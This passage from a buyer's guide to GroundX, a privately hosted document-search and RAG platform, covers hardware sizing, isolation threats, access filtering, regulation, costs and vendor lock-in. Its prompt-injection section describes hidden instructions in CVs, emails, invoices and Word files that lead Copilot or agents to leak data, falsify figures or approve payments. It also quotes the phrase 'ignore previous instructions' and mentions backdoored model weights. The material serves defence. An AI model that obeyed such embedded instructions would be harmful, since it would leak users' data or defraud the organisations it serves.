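SourcePulse's *groundx-on-prem*, an automatic summary of the repository made in April 2026, still listed 48 GB for the ranker, so a buyer may see both sets of numbers.

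Most of the difference in GPU memory comes from the ranker. According to the older page, each copy of the ranker needs up to 1.1 GB, and a 16 GB card runs 14 copies. Three such cards (48 GB) run 42 copies, while 8 GB has room for about seven. If the ranker hasn't changed, the smaller installation should order search results just as well but handle fewer searches at once, which would suit a pilot with ten users better than a call centre with a thousand.

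The current figures are best treated as the minimum for getting started, because 19.5 GB of RAM is very little for a search engine, two databases and GroundX's own programs. The disk will also fill up as documents arrive. If GroundX keeps a 300 KB picture of each page, a million pages need 300 GB for the pictures alone.

Cards with a total of 56 GB of memory may not be enough to run the system. The summary service alone needs 40 GB, which might not divide neatly across smaller cards. Kubernetes also normally gives a whole GPU to one pod, so the three services may need three cards even if one card has enough memory for all of them. NVIDIA's software can divide a card, but someone has to set that up. The AWS installation in early 2025 used six machines with GPUs.

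Adding Qwen3.6 27B at 8 bits as the answering LLM raises the total memory needed from 56 to 83 GB, not counting the LLM's working memory. A separate model for the agent would add more, but most organisations would probably use one model for both jobs.

The GPUs must be NVIDIA's, and EyeLevel's public images run only on x86 processors, the usual type from Intel and AMD. The small GB10 computers in the forum discussion have Arm processors, so they can't run those images. They could run the LLM, but GroundX would need the Arm version that EyeLevel builds on request.

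### Can one GPU process 150 million pages a month?

Red Hat's catalogue entry claims that modest GPUs can ingest nearly 1 million pages a month, and that an A100, a powerful NVIDIA card from 2020, can ingest more than 150 million. A 30-day month has 2,592,000 seconds, so the second claim works out as

150,000,000 / 2,592,000 ≈ 58 pages per second

or one page every 17 milliseconds, day and night.

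That is very hard to believe for GroundX's full processing. For each page, the GPU has to find the regions, write two descriptions of every table and figure, and add context. A generous rate for a vision-language model on an A100 is 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per second across all the pages being processed. Even if the card did nothing but write at that rate, it could produce only 86 tokens per page, or about 65 words. The record for a single small table can easily be longer.

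EyeLevel's prices also make 58 pages a second on one A100 seem unlikely. *Build enterprise-grade RAG on our managed cloud* equates 250 million tokens with about 30,000 pages, or 8,300 tokens a page, so that speed would mean more than 480,000 tokens a second. EyeLevel doesn't explain which tokens it counts. Many are probably text that a model reads, which is much faster than writing, but one A100 would still struggle to get anywhere near that rate.

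The gap between the two claims is also hard to explain by the difference in hardware. An A100 has roughly five times the speed and memory bandwidth of NVIDIA's T4, one of the cheaper cards in EyeLevel's AWS setup. That could increase 1 million pages to 5 million, or perhaps 10 million with careful tuning, but not to 150 million.

EyeLevel also seems to have had little chance to observe such a rate. In early 2025 it advertised that it had processed more than 2 billion tokens in total, or about 240,000 pages at its own ratio. One A100 running at the claimed speed would have processed them in 70 minutes. Even if EyeLevel has processed 200 times as much since then, one card could have done that work in ten days.

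The figure may be a typing error, or it may refer to the basic level of processing, which skips the model-based steps. Either way, it is too unreliable to use for planning. The claim of about 2.6 seconds a page on modest GPUs is much more plausible. At that speed, 100,000 pages take three days, and an archive of 5 million pages takes five months.

A buyer can find out in an afternoon which rate to expect by timing how long the system takes to load 1,000 typical pages at the full level. This would take 43 minutes at the slower rate and 17 seconds at the faster one. The pages should include the usual share of tables and scans, and the answering LLM should be running too if it will share the same GPUs. The result may also depend on the edition tested, because EyeLevel advertises faster processing in the commercial version. An air-gapped organisation can't rent extra GPUs for the first few months,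 so it needs the result before it orders the hardware.

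## What isolation protects and what it leaves exposed

A confidential document collection faces about six threats, and isolation works much better against some than others. The table compares three private settings with the simplest alternative, sending the documents to an outside AI service over the internet. It assumes the LLM runs in the same place as GroundX.

| Threat | Private cloud | On-premises | Air-gapped |
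|---|---|---|---|
| The AI provider reads or keeps the data | Removes it | Removes it | Removes it |
| A foreign authority demands the data | Reduces it, depending on who owns the cloud company | Reduces it | Reduces it |
| Someone intercepts the data on its way | Reduces it | Reduces it | Removes it, except inside the network |
| An outsider breaks in | Leaves it | Leaves it | Reduces it greatly |
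| An insider reads too much | Leaves it | Leaves it | Leaves it |
| A false or hostile document gets in | Leaves it | Leaves it | Leaves it, but limits the damage |

Contracts already reduce the risk from AI providers. In *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*, OpenAI offers healthcare customers the contract that American health-privacy law requires, and lets eligible business customers choose the region where it stores their content. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep inputs and outputs only for a limited period unless the law requires longer, according to CompScience's *Trust and Security*. In 2025, for example, a US court hearing The New York Times's copyright lawsuit ordered OpenAI to keep chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted.

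Whether a foreign government can demand data depends on who controls it as well as where it is stored. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can demand data that an American provider controls even if it is stored abroad. If a German insurer rents Amazon's machines in Frankfurt, American authorities can therefore demand the insurer's data from Amazon. If the insurer moves the data into its own building, Amazon no longer controls it, but a court can still order the insurer to hand over files, even air-gapped ones, especially if the insurer has an American branch.

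Encryption protects against most interception. EyeLevel's *GroundX Security* promises encryption for all data, whether stored or in transit, but EyeLevel's sample code for OpenShift uses plain HTTP, which is unencrypted. With an air gap, a thief would target the disks that people use to carry data in and out.

An outside attacker with a stolen password can still get into a private cloud or an on-premises system that has an internet connection. Moving from a large cloud company to a small server room could make a break-in easier, because the organisation takes over security work the cloud company used to do. To get into an air-gapped system, the attacker needs a disk, a supplier or a person inside.

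### The salary file and the staff assistant

Once outsiders can't get in, the biggest remaining risk is probably that an employee will ask a routine question and get an answer drawn from files they aren't allowed to open. A file server keeps a list of who may open each file. GroundX copies text from the files into an index, but the index won't include those permissions unless someone copies them too.

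Suppose the imaginary insurer loads its shared drive into GroundX and gives all staff an assistant. The account that loads the files can open everything, including the personnel department's salary spreadsheet. GroundX turns one row into the sentence "The head of claims earns $182,000." A trainee who can't open the spreadsheet asks the assistant what the head of claims earns. The assistant searches with its own key, finds the sentence and answers. The file server doesn't block this, because neither the trainee nor the assistant opens the spreadsheet.

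Telling the LLM to keep salaries secret is a weak fix. The LLM has already received the sentence, and the trainee can ask again in other words, such as "Does anyone in claims earn more than $150,000?" The search itself has to leave the sentence out:

1. When the insurer loads the salary file, it attaches a label naming the groups that may read it.
2. When the trainee signs in, the assistant looks up the trainee's groups in the staff directory.
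3. The assistant adds those groups to the search as a filter.
4. The search returns only passages whose labels match.

GroundX can store the labels and apply the filter. EyeLevel's *Filtering Content* gives roles and security levels as examples of labels, which GroundX copies to every piece of the document. The trainee's search could carry this filter:

```json
{"roles": {"$in": ["all_staff", "claims"]}}
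```

A salary file labelled only "personnel" wouldn't match the filter. But the customer has to write the code that checks who is asking, and if that code leaves out the filter by mistake, the search covers the whole bucket. The filter therefore belongs in server code that the employee can't edit. AI agents need the same restriction, because an agent that holds the key and writes its own searches could leave the filter out.

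The wording of the filter also matters. A rule that lists the permitted groups would hide a salary file that somebody forgot to label, but a rule that allows "everything except personnel files" might show it to everyone. GroundX bases its filters on those of the database MongoDB, where an exclusion rule like this also matches documents with no label.

EyeLevel's marketing makes access control sound easier than it is. On its security page, EyeLevel says GroundX "integrates seamlessly" with role-based access control (RBAC), which grants permissions according to a person's job. But according to its current technical documentation, customers' API keys provide neither RBAC nor single sign-on. Both statements can be true if "integrates" means that customers can build their own access control with filters. EyeLevel also mentions RBAC on its hosting page, next to Kubernetes, which has its own roles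 that control who may administer the pods. Those roles don't control who may read a salary file, so a buyer who sees "RBAC" on a checklist should ask which kind it is.

Other search products do more of this work. Microsoft's Azure AI Search offers the same filter method and a stricter one, which was still in preview in the May 2026 version. In the stricter method, the application sends proof of who has signed in, and the search service checks that person's identity and groups against the permissions stored with each document. Glean's *Overview* describes similar controls for Glean's workplace search.

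Even then, the index holds a copy of the permissions, which can be out of date. Microsoft's service applies changed rights only after it has synchronised them, and some changes that a SharePoint file inherits from its folder need a separate refresh. A GroundX customer also has to build the synchronisation. If the personnel department closes a folder to the claims team on Monday but the labels don't change until Saturday, the assistant will keep giving the team its contents for five days.

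Links are another way around the filter. By default, the source links in GroundX's search results are public and never expire. On an isolated network, anyone with access to the network and the link can presumably open the source. So if the personnel director pastes an answer and its source link into a message, every recipient may be able to open the whole spreadsheet.

GroundX also has protected links, which require authentication every time a file is read, and share links, which expire. EyeLevel leaves the preparation to the customer, who must check that the storage itself is private, that the programs serving the files are compatible versions, and that existing files are also protected. The customer should also try to open the cropped pictures and the X-Ray file without permission, because they can contain the same salaries.

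For a few very sensitive files, a separate bucket that the staff assistant never searches is simpler. EyeLevel prefers filters to large numbers of buckets, but mainly for search quality, and the assistant wouldn't be searching this bucket.

A quick way to test the whole arrangement is to add an invented employee with an odd salary, such as $123,457, to the spreadsheet and then ask about that person from a trainee's account. If the figure appears, the arrangement has failed the test.

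### Documents that give orders

Prompt injection is text in a document or message that an AI system wrongly obeys as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's AI that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the AI to approve it for interview, and the AI may obey. David C doubts that anyone will ever fully fix prompt injection.

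His reason is that an LLM receives its instructions and the document as one run of text and predicts what comes next. Databases once had a similar problem, SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form could run as a command. Programmers solved it by sending commands and data separately, but an LLM doesn't separate them internally. Training the model to prioritize its instructions, or clearly marking the document as data, makes an attack harder. Blocking known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" does little, because an attacker can always reword them.

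In GroundX, both the model that describes pages during loading and the LLM that writes answers may follow hostile instructions in a document. If the first model does, a false description could stay in the index for years beside a link to a page that looks normal. A buyer can test both models by hiding a harmless instruction in a document, such as one to put the word "pineapple" in every summary.

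In a recent example, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), a report for the security company Cato Networks, described three ways to steal data through Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's email, chats and files. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), the attacker sends an email containing hidden instructions, which the victim doesn't have to open. When the victim later asks Copilot an ordinary question, Copilot retrieves the email along with other material. It then follows the instructions and sends private data to the attacker's server, using an image address, a link in a saved file, or code.

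Microsoft closed the three routes on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November 2026, and the researchers knew of no real attacks. But closing these routes doesn't stop the model from following new hidden instructions. Microsoft had already fixed a similar flaw, EchoLeak, in 2025.

Google had a similar problem with a system closer to GroundX. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data* describes GeminiJack, in which an attacker planted instructions in content that Google's RAG system then retrieved. According to SC Media, Google resolved it by November 2025 without publishing the technical details.

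### What hostile documents can do without the internet

All three ReLeak attacks send the data to a server on the internet, so an air gap would have stopped the theft. An air gap is also more dependable than a software rule against outgoing traffic. AIAIAI.FYI notes that Copilot's documented block on such traffic failed.

But hidden instructions can do harm without sending anything out. *Microsoft Copilot's 'Word worm' still works 144 days after disclosure* (Constantin, 2026) describes a demonstration by Håkon Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist. Hidden text in a Word document made Copilot change the figures in a report and copy the same hidden text into the finished file, which could then infect the next one. Måløy told Microsoft about the attack in March 2026, and it still worked in late July after two fixes. The attacker doesn't need a connection to the victim's network.

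An insurer's claims department is especially exposed because its job is to read what outsiders send. A repair garage's invoice could contain a hidden line that makes the assistant report twice the actual repair estimate. If the assistant is an agent that can approve payments, the line could also contain an instruction to pay the invoice.

David C passes on the rule that when an LLM processes text from someone, its permissions should drop to that person's. An agent that has just read a garage's invoice shouldn't be able to approve it, because the garage couldn't. Ordinary code has to enforce this limit, since an attacker may have fooled the model.

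Data can also end up in the wrong place inside the network. A tricked agent might copy salary data into a shared folder, and someone might then take it out of the building in an approved report.

A false document can mislead the assistant without hidden instructions. If someone loads a forged policy, or last year's policy under this year's date, the assistant can give a wrong answer that the collection fully supports. Isolation doesn't help with that, or with the unsupported answers that LLMs gave in the benchmark tests. Limiting who may add documents, recording who approved each one, and removing old versions all help keep false documents out of the collection.

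### What isolation makes worse

When researchers found EchoLeak, Microsoft fixed it on its own servers and customers didn't have to do anything, according to SecurityWeek. A GroundX customer has to install every fix, including those for the databases, the search engine, Linux, Kubernetes and the GPU drivers.

Suppose an air-gapped site brings in updates once a month and tests them for a week. A fix will wait an average of about 15 days for the next transfer and 7 more for testing, or roughly three weeks. That delay is tolerable for a flaw that attackers can exploit only over the internet, but more worrying for a flaw in the software that opens PDFs, because a malicious document can carry the attack into the site.

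EyeLevel's security page offers enterprise customers "CVE-free" container images. CVE is a public catalogue of known security flaws that grows every day, so an image can be free of listed flaws only as of its last scan. The hosting page lists unlimited updates among the benefits of the commercial licence. A buyer should ask how soon EyeLevel supplies a new image after a serious flaw becomes public, and have the answer written into the contract.

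Models at an isolated site also become outdated. Newer hosted models may resist prompt injection better, but the site gets such improvements only when someone carries in a new model and tests it.

Isolation also means fewer people are watching for attacks. A large cloud company sees attacks on many customers and can recognise a pattern that one customer would miss, while an isolated site has only its own staff and logs. David C suggests logging enough to spot suspicious activity, possibly including everything the LLM reads and writes. Failed attempts to use a tool are worth an alert, because an attacker will probably need several tries. NVIDIA's *Security Best Practices*, written for its Run:ai platform, recommends regular audits and giving each role as little access as possible. The log needs the same protection, since it may contain every question about salaries and the answers.

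An isolated network still relies on files from outside suppliers. A checksum can show that a file hasn't changed since the supplier published it, but if an attacker altered the file in the supplier's systems before publication, the checksum would still be valid.

Model weights are harder to inspect than programs. Nobody can work out how a model will behave by reading its billions of weights, and a model trained to misbehave only when its input contains one rare phrase would pass most tests. Files in some older weight formats can also run code when a program loads them. The safetensors format stores only data, so it is the better choice where a supplier offers it.

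### Do the rules require isolation?

Mitchell gave no source for the list of sectors that often need isolated systems. The main laws support a weaker claim, because they require an organisation to control its data and answer for its suppliers but usually let it choose where the computers are.

| Rules | Must the data stay in one place? | Is a contract with a cloud provider enough? |
|---|---|---|
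| US health privacy (HIPAA) | No | Yes, if it includes the required terms |
| EU data protection (GDPR) | No, but sending data outside Europe needs a legal basis | Usually |
| EU financial resilience (DORA) | No, but the contract must name the locations | Yes, with extra terms |
| US defence, unclassified | Sometimes | Only if the provider meets the government's security baseline |
| US defence, classified | Yes, on authorised systems | Not with an ordinary commercial cloud |

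**Health.** HIPAA lets a hospital give patient records to an outside company that signs a business associate agreement, a contract to protect them. OpenAI offers one. The US health department's guidance on cloud computing doesn't forbid storing records abroad, but the hospital has to consider the location when it assesses its risks. A state or a client may set stricter terms.

HIPAA also applies to systems that a hospital runs on its own premises. It requires each user to have a separate identifier and the system to record activity. An on-premises assistant that sends every question to GroundX under one shared key would not meet these requirements unless the application in front of it records who asked what.

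**Personal data.** Article 28 of the GDPR requires a written contract under which the supplier handles personal data only on the customer's instructions. Sending the data outside the European Economic Area needs a further basis, such as standard contract clauses approved by the European Commission or a Commission decision that the destination protects data adequately.

For a private GroundX deployment, Article 25 may cause more trouble than the rules on data location. It requires organisations to ensure that personal data isn't open by default to an indefinite number of people. GroundX's default of public links that never expire would be hard to defend under that rule, so a European customer should change it before loading any personal files.

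The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms in the EU since January 2025. Under Article 30, a contract for computing services must name the regions or countries where the supplier provides the service and processes data, and the supplier must give notice before changing them. If the service supports an important function, the firm also needs the right to inspect and audit the supplier, and a plan for ending the contract.

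DORA still requires a bank that runs its own copy of GroundX to patch, test and back up the system. But the bank can leave the supplier more easily, because the installed copy can keep running for a while if the supplier fails.

Some countries have strict rules on where data is stored. Since 2018, for example, the Reserve Bank of India has required payment companies to store their payment data in India, but a cloud provider's data centre there can satisfy such a rule. An insurer or builder that says it needs an air gap should be able to point to the law or client contract that requires one.

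Ordinary cloud contracts most often fall short in defence. Under DFARS 252.204-7012, a standard clause in American defence contracts, a contractor may put sensitive but unclassified information in an outside cloud only if the provider meets requirements equivalent to the "Moderate" baseline of FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services. The provider must also accept terms on reporting security incidents. EyeLevel says whoever deploys GroundX is responsible for certifications such as FedRAMP, so installing it doesn't by itself provide any approval.

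Under ITAR, the export rules for military technical data, storing such data with a cloud company generally doesn't count as an export if it stays encrypted from sender to recipient and no third party can decrypt it. A hosted LLM can't read an encrypted drawing, so this exemption is little use for AI. The contractor would instead have to ensure that no unauthorised foreign person could access the data, and may find it easiest to host the model itself.

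Classified documents need a system that the government has authorised for their level of secrecy, but it doesn't have to be in the contractor's own building. Amazon and Microsoft both run separate clouds for secret and top-secret US government work, with no connection to the public internet.

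## What it costs and how it compares with other options

As of August 2026, EyeLevel publishes no prices for GroundX and offers only a "Get a Quote" button for both the managed cloud and the private version. It used to list a Pro plan for the managed cloud at $500 a month for about 30,000 pages, or 1.7 cents a page. That price allows a rough estimate, but a buyer could receive a very different quote.

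EyeLevel offers development firms and resellers a percentage of sales for the length of any contract, so buyers who come to GroundX through a consultant should ask what the consultant earns from the sale.

### Is the private version free and open source?

EyeLevel's installation guides for AWS and OpenShift both describe the private version as "free, open source" and mention no limit on commercial use. But on its hosting page, EyeLevel offers the free licence only for non-commercial applications. It sells businesses a commercial licence, though they may download the free version to try it first.

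A licence with that limit isn't open source in the usual sense. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition, says a licence must not restrict what people use the program for, for example by barring use in a business. So either the licence allows commercial use and the hosting page is wrong, or the guides misuse the term. An insurer shouldn't assume that commercial use is allowed, because answering staff questions about claims is part of its business, even if it never sells access to the assistant.

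The licence file in the download should state the terms. A buyer has to open it because the repository's introduction doesn't state the licence, as SourcePulse noted in April 2026. The two guides also use different repositories (`eyelevel-iac` for AWS and `groundx-on-prem` for OpenShift), which could have different licences. A licence for the installation scripts doesn't necessarily cover the programs in the container images or the model weights. EyeLevel should confirm in writing what a business may do with all three.

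Besides support and faster processing, the commercial version includes "premium ingest", in which a person helps make sure GroundX has processed every page correctly. This is a little surprising, because the company promises on its home page to replace human review. A buyer with an air-gapped network should ask who employs this person and how they would see the pages.

### What the standard agreement allows

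EyeLevel's *End User License Agreement* covers the managed cloud and copies that customers run themselves. EyeLevel last updated it in January 2025, before the sale to Valantor.

One clause, which could cause trouble even before a purchase, forbids customers from using the products to monitor their availability, performance or functionality, or for any other benchmarking. Read literally, it rules out the 200-question accuracy test and the routine monitoring that a bank does on any important system. EyeLevel invites businesses to try the software, so it probably wouldn't object to a private test. But a customer that published a comparison with a rival could be in breach. That may be one reason independent results for GroundX are so hard to find. A customer could ask for written permission first, at no cost.

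Under the agreement, EyeLevel promises that GroundX will work as its documentation describes, but doesn't warrant that its answers will be accurate or complete. Its total liability is limited to what the customer paid in the 12 months before the problem, which is nothing for users of the free version. A customer buying GroundX for its advertised 99% accuracy should get that figure in the contract, along with what it measures and which documents it applies to.

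The order form is the place for such changes, because it overrides the standard agreement. Terms that the customer prints on its own purchase order have no effect. Some of the other defaults are also worth changing there:

- EyeLevel can change its fees with 30 days' notice.
- The licence renews automatically unless the customer gives notice at least 30 days beforehand.
- EyeLevel may name the customer in its marketing unless the customer objects in writing, as a defence contractor probably should.

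The website says customers can cancel at any time, but the agreement calls payment obligations "non-cancelable". Both could be true if cancelling only prevents the next renewal.

### When running your own copy costs less

The table shows the monthly cost of the default AWS machines that EyeLevel listed in early 2025, based on Amazon's approximate pay-as-you-go rates for the eastern United States and a 730-hour month. Rates change, and the current scripts may create a different set of machines, so a budget needs a new estimate from Amazon's calculator.

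| Item | Price each | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m6a.xlarge (no GPU) | $0.173 an hour | $252 |
| 3 t3a.medium (no GPU) | $0.038 an hour | $82 |
| 1 g4dn.xlarge (GPU) | $0.526 an hour | $384 |
| 3 g4dn.2xlarge (GPU) | $0.752 an hour | $1,647 |
| 2 g5.xlarge (GPU) | $1.006 an hour | $1,469 |
| Amazon's Kubernetes service | $0.10 an hour | $73 |
| 300 GB of disk | $0.10 per GB a month | $30 |
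| **Total** | | **$3,937** |

The six GPU machines make up $3,500 of the total. At the old Pro rate, the managed cloud would charge the same amount for

3,937 / 0.01667 ≈ 236,000 pages a month

Below that volume, the managed cloud is cheaper. The real break-even point is probably higher, because EyeLevel gives volume discounts. If it charged a large customer 1 cent a page, the break-even point would rise to 394,000 pages. Amazon's discounts for customers who commit to a year or more would lower the break-even point.

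A university might be able to run GroundX for little more than the cost of the machines. A business has to add the commercial licence, and everyone needs staff. The next figures are invented to show how much these costs matter:

- **Staff:** a quarter of the time of an engineer who costs $200,000 a year, or $4,167 a month.
- **Licence:** $60,000 a year, or $5,000 a month.
- **Answering LLM:** one machine with a 48 GB GPU, at about $1,360 a month. It replaces a hosted model that would cost $195 for 10,000 questions, if each question used 5,000 tokens of input at $3 per million and 300 tokens of output at $15 per million. The difference is $1,165.

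DigitalOcean's *Inference Pricing* lists prices per million tokens for current hosted models, which a reader can substitute for the last assumption.

| Costs included | Total per month | Break-even volume |
|---|---|---|
| Machines only | $3,937 | 236,000 pages |
| Plus staff | $8,104 | 486,000 |
| Plus licence | $13,104 | 786,000 |
| Plus local LLM | $14,269 | 856,000 |

Each extra $1,000 a month raises the break-even point by 60,000 pages. One full-time engineer would raise it by a million pages, so the estimate depends more on staffing than on the choice of machines. An air-gapped site, with its disk transfers and test cluster, will probably need more than a quarter of someone's time.

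These volumes are also monthly, whereas most organisations load a large archive once and then add a little each month. Suppose the imaginary insurer has 500,000 old pages and adds 10,000 a month. At the old rate, the managed cloud would charge about $8,300 for the archive and $500 a month after that, or roughly $14,300 in the first year. The default machines would cost $47,000, excluding staff and any licence.

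The insurer could reduce this cost by switching off the GPU machines that process documents when it has no documents to load. Judging by their memory, three of the six seem to do that job, and they cost about $1,850 a month. Running them for the first month and then only for a day or so each month would cut the year's bill to about $27,000, still nearly twice the price of the managed cloud.

Saving money is rarely a good reason to run GroundX privately. An organisation that must keep its documents on its own systems can't use the managed cloud, so it is more useful to compare GroundX with other software that can run on those systems.

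### Is GroundX the only product of its kind?

EyeLevel claims that no other platform was built for "high performance" document reading and RAG across isolated networks, a customer's own data centre and the cloud, but that is hard to defend. Cloudera's *Installing RAG Studio in Air-gapped environments* describes how to install Cloudera's RAG product without an internet connection, using a container image that already includes the code and its dependencies. EyeLevel would need to test the two products side by side to show that RAG Studio isn't "high performance".

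EyeLevel makes a similar claim on its hosting page, that GroundX is the only RAG platform built on Kubernetes and fine-tuned open-source models. Other products also run on Kubernetes. AWS lists a Kubernetes package of Intel's AI for Enterprise RAG, which runs on Intel's Xeon processors, and GT Edge AI's *GT AI OS* is a self-hosted Kubernetes platform with agents, chat and document search. EyeLevel's fine-tuned models may well read pages better than these products do. Buyers can test that, and it would be a good reason to buy GroundX.

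An organisation can build a similar system from free software. Docling, the open-source parser from the Databricks tests, can run offline once someone has downloaded its models, and OpenSearch, which GroundX itself uses, can handle search. For the embedding model and reranker, Elastic offers 28 Jina AI models in containers that make no outside connections and need no licence server (*On-prem in under 5 minutes*). Jina has released several of its models for non-commercial use only, so a business has to check the licence here too.

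Red Hat offers a more complete starting point, a blueprint for a whole RAG application (Agarwal, 2026, *Deploy an enterprise RAG chatbot with Red Hat OpenShift AI*). According to Red Hat's *Centralize company knowledge with an Enterprise RAG Chatbot*, the blueprint's LLM needs only one GPU with 24 GB of memory, and an optional model that screens for unsafe content needs a second. A g5.xlarge has one such GPU and costs about $734 a month. GroundX needs much more GPU memory, mainly because it runs several models over every page. Whether the extra processing is worth the money depends on how many pages have difficult tables and figures.

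**Large suppliers.** Microsoft sells Azure's document-reading software in containers that can run disconnected, but only to customers it approves and who pay for a commitment in advance. Google sells its Gemini models on air-gapped hardware, which could give an isolated site a stronger LLM than the open-weight models it would otherwise use. Mistral has a toolkit whose steps resemble GroundX's. Its *Ingestion* describes software that extracts the text, splits it into pieces, and can have an LLM summarize each piece before indexing. The examples call Mistral's hosted service, so an air-gapped customer would have to replace the hosted parts with local ones.

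| Option | Without internet | Tables and figures | Outside test results | Licence | Price | Maintainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GroundX | Yes, according to EyeLevel | Describes both in text | None known | Free for non-commercial use; otherwise commercial | By quote | EyeLevel, a Valantor subsidiary |
| Docling and OpenSearch | Yes, after downloading the models | Keeps table structure; needs an extra model to describe figures | Docling: 38.4% in Databricks' test, against 50.4% for Databricks' parser | Open source | Free, plus staff and machines | Open-source projects under the Linux Foundation |
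| Red Hat's blueprint | Customer must arrange it | Needs testing | None known | Public code on a commercial platform | OpenShift AI subscription | Red Hat, then the customer |
| Cloudera RAG Studio | Yes, with published instructions | Needs testing | None known | Commercial platform | Platform subscription | Cloudera |
| GT AI OS | Self-hosted; ask about offline installation | Needs testing | None known | Some features need an enterprise licence | By quote for those features | GT Edge AI |
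| Microsoft's disconnected containers | Yes, with approval | Reads tables; figures need another model | None known for the offline version | Commercial | Paid commitment | Microsoft |
| Gemini on Google's air-gapped hardware | Yes | Reads page images | 18.1% in Databricks' test, for an older hosted model | Commercial | By quote | Google |

The two sets of scores come from different setups, so a buyer can't use them to rank Docling against Gemini. For most of the table, the buyer has only the suppliers' descriptions.

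### Which one to choose

**A hosted service is enough**, whether EyeLevel's or another provider's, if the organisation's contracts allow the documents to leave its systems and it loads fewer pages than the break-even volume. If the documents are short, giving the PDFs straight to a current hosted model may work just as well, and trying that first takes an afternoon. The results also show how well a private system would have to perform to match the hosted model.

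**Open parts make sense** for an organisation that already has engineers who can maintain them, particularly if most of its documents are plain text with simple tables. But free software can be expensive to assemble and maintain. If two of the $200,000 engineers need three months to build the system, and maintaining it takes a quarter of an engineer more than maintaining GroundX, the cost over three years is $250,000, compared with $180,000 for the imaginary GroundX licence. Building would be cheaper only if the licence cost more than about $83,000 a year.

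**Buying GroundX makes sense** if it clearly outperforms the open parts on the organisation's own documents, with the same local LLM, and if mistakes are expensive. In the earlier 200-question example, GroundX beat a cheaper system by six percentage points. At 10,000 questions a month, that would mean 600 fewer wrong answers. If each wrong answer costs $10 of someone's time, the improvement is worth $6,000 a month, slightly more than the assumed licence fee. A two-point improvement would be worth only $2,000 a month.

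A customer can also buy just the document reader and run it in EyeLevel's ingest-only mode. According to GroundX's Red Hat catalogue entry, many customers export the reader's JSON output into their own search systems. This setup leaves less to replace if the supplier stops supporting the product.

### Depending on EyeLevel

EyeLevel is a small company with a new owner whose finances aren't public. Its public repository was still active before the sale. In April 2026, SourcePulse recorded a change within the previous two weeks and two proposed changes within the previous month. However, the software was still in "open beta", and an early-2025 copy of the repository listed only four contributors. EyeLevel also has closed-source versions, so these numbers may not include most of its work.

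A private copy can technically keep running if the supplier fails, but the customer may lose the legal right to use it. When the standard agreement ends for any reason, the customer must uninstall every copy and certify that it has done so. If EyeLevel became insolvent, the customer could end the agreement, but would then have to remove the software.

It is also unclear who owns the descriptions that GroundX writes while loading documents. EyeLevel tells customers on its website that they own the system's outputs. The agreement gives them a permanent licence to use outputs, but defines an output as something presented in response to a user's question or request. GroundX writes its description of a table, for example, before anyone asks about it, so the description may not count as an output. EyeLevel and a departing customer could therefore disagree about whether the customer may keep it.

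Valantor's ownership doesn't necessarily help the customer, because a parent company generally isn't responsible for its subsidiary's debts. The agreement is with Eyelevel.ai LLC but later describes the company as a Delaware corporation, which is a different legal form. The customer's lawyer should confirm which legal entity is signing.

Most of these problems are fixable before signing, when a small supplier wants the sale:

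| Problem | Standard agreement | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| EyeLevel closes or drops GroundX | Customer must uninstall when the agreement ends | Permanent right to use the last version, and access to the source code for repairs |
| Customer wants to leave | EyeLevel has no duty to help extract data from a private installation | Right to keep all X-Ray records, and six months' use while moving |
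| Support stops | Updates only if the order form includes them | Support for a fixed period, such as five years, with deadlines for security fixes |
| EyeLevel gets another owner | Either side can transfer the contract without consent | Advance notice, including for a sale of shares, and the right to leave with a refund |
| Fees rise | 30 days' notice | A limit on increases for the whole period |
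| EyeLevel can't meet its obligations | Liability limited to 12 months' fees | A guarantee from Valantor |

Customers usually protect their access to source code through escrow, in which an independent company holds a copy and releases it if the supplier stops supporting the product. An air-gapped customer already has the container images and should have the model weights, so it mainly needs the legal right to keep using them. Without the source code, though, it may be unable to fix a security flaw in EyeLevel's own programs.

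The right to export data is useful only if the export works, so once a year the customer could load the X-Ray records for 100 documents into another search system and rerun some of its test questions. The customer should transfer the text and have the new system create its own vectors, because vectors from one embedding model are generally useless with another. It should also store the original files separately, since a future parser may read them better than GroundX did.
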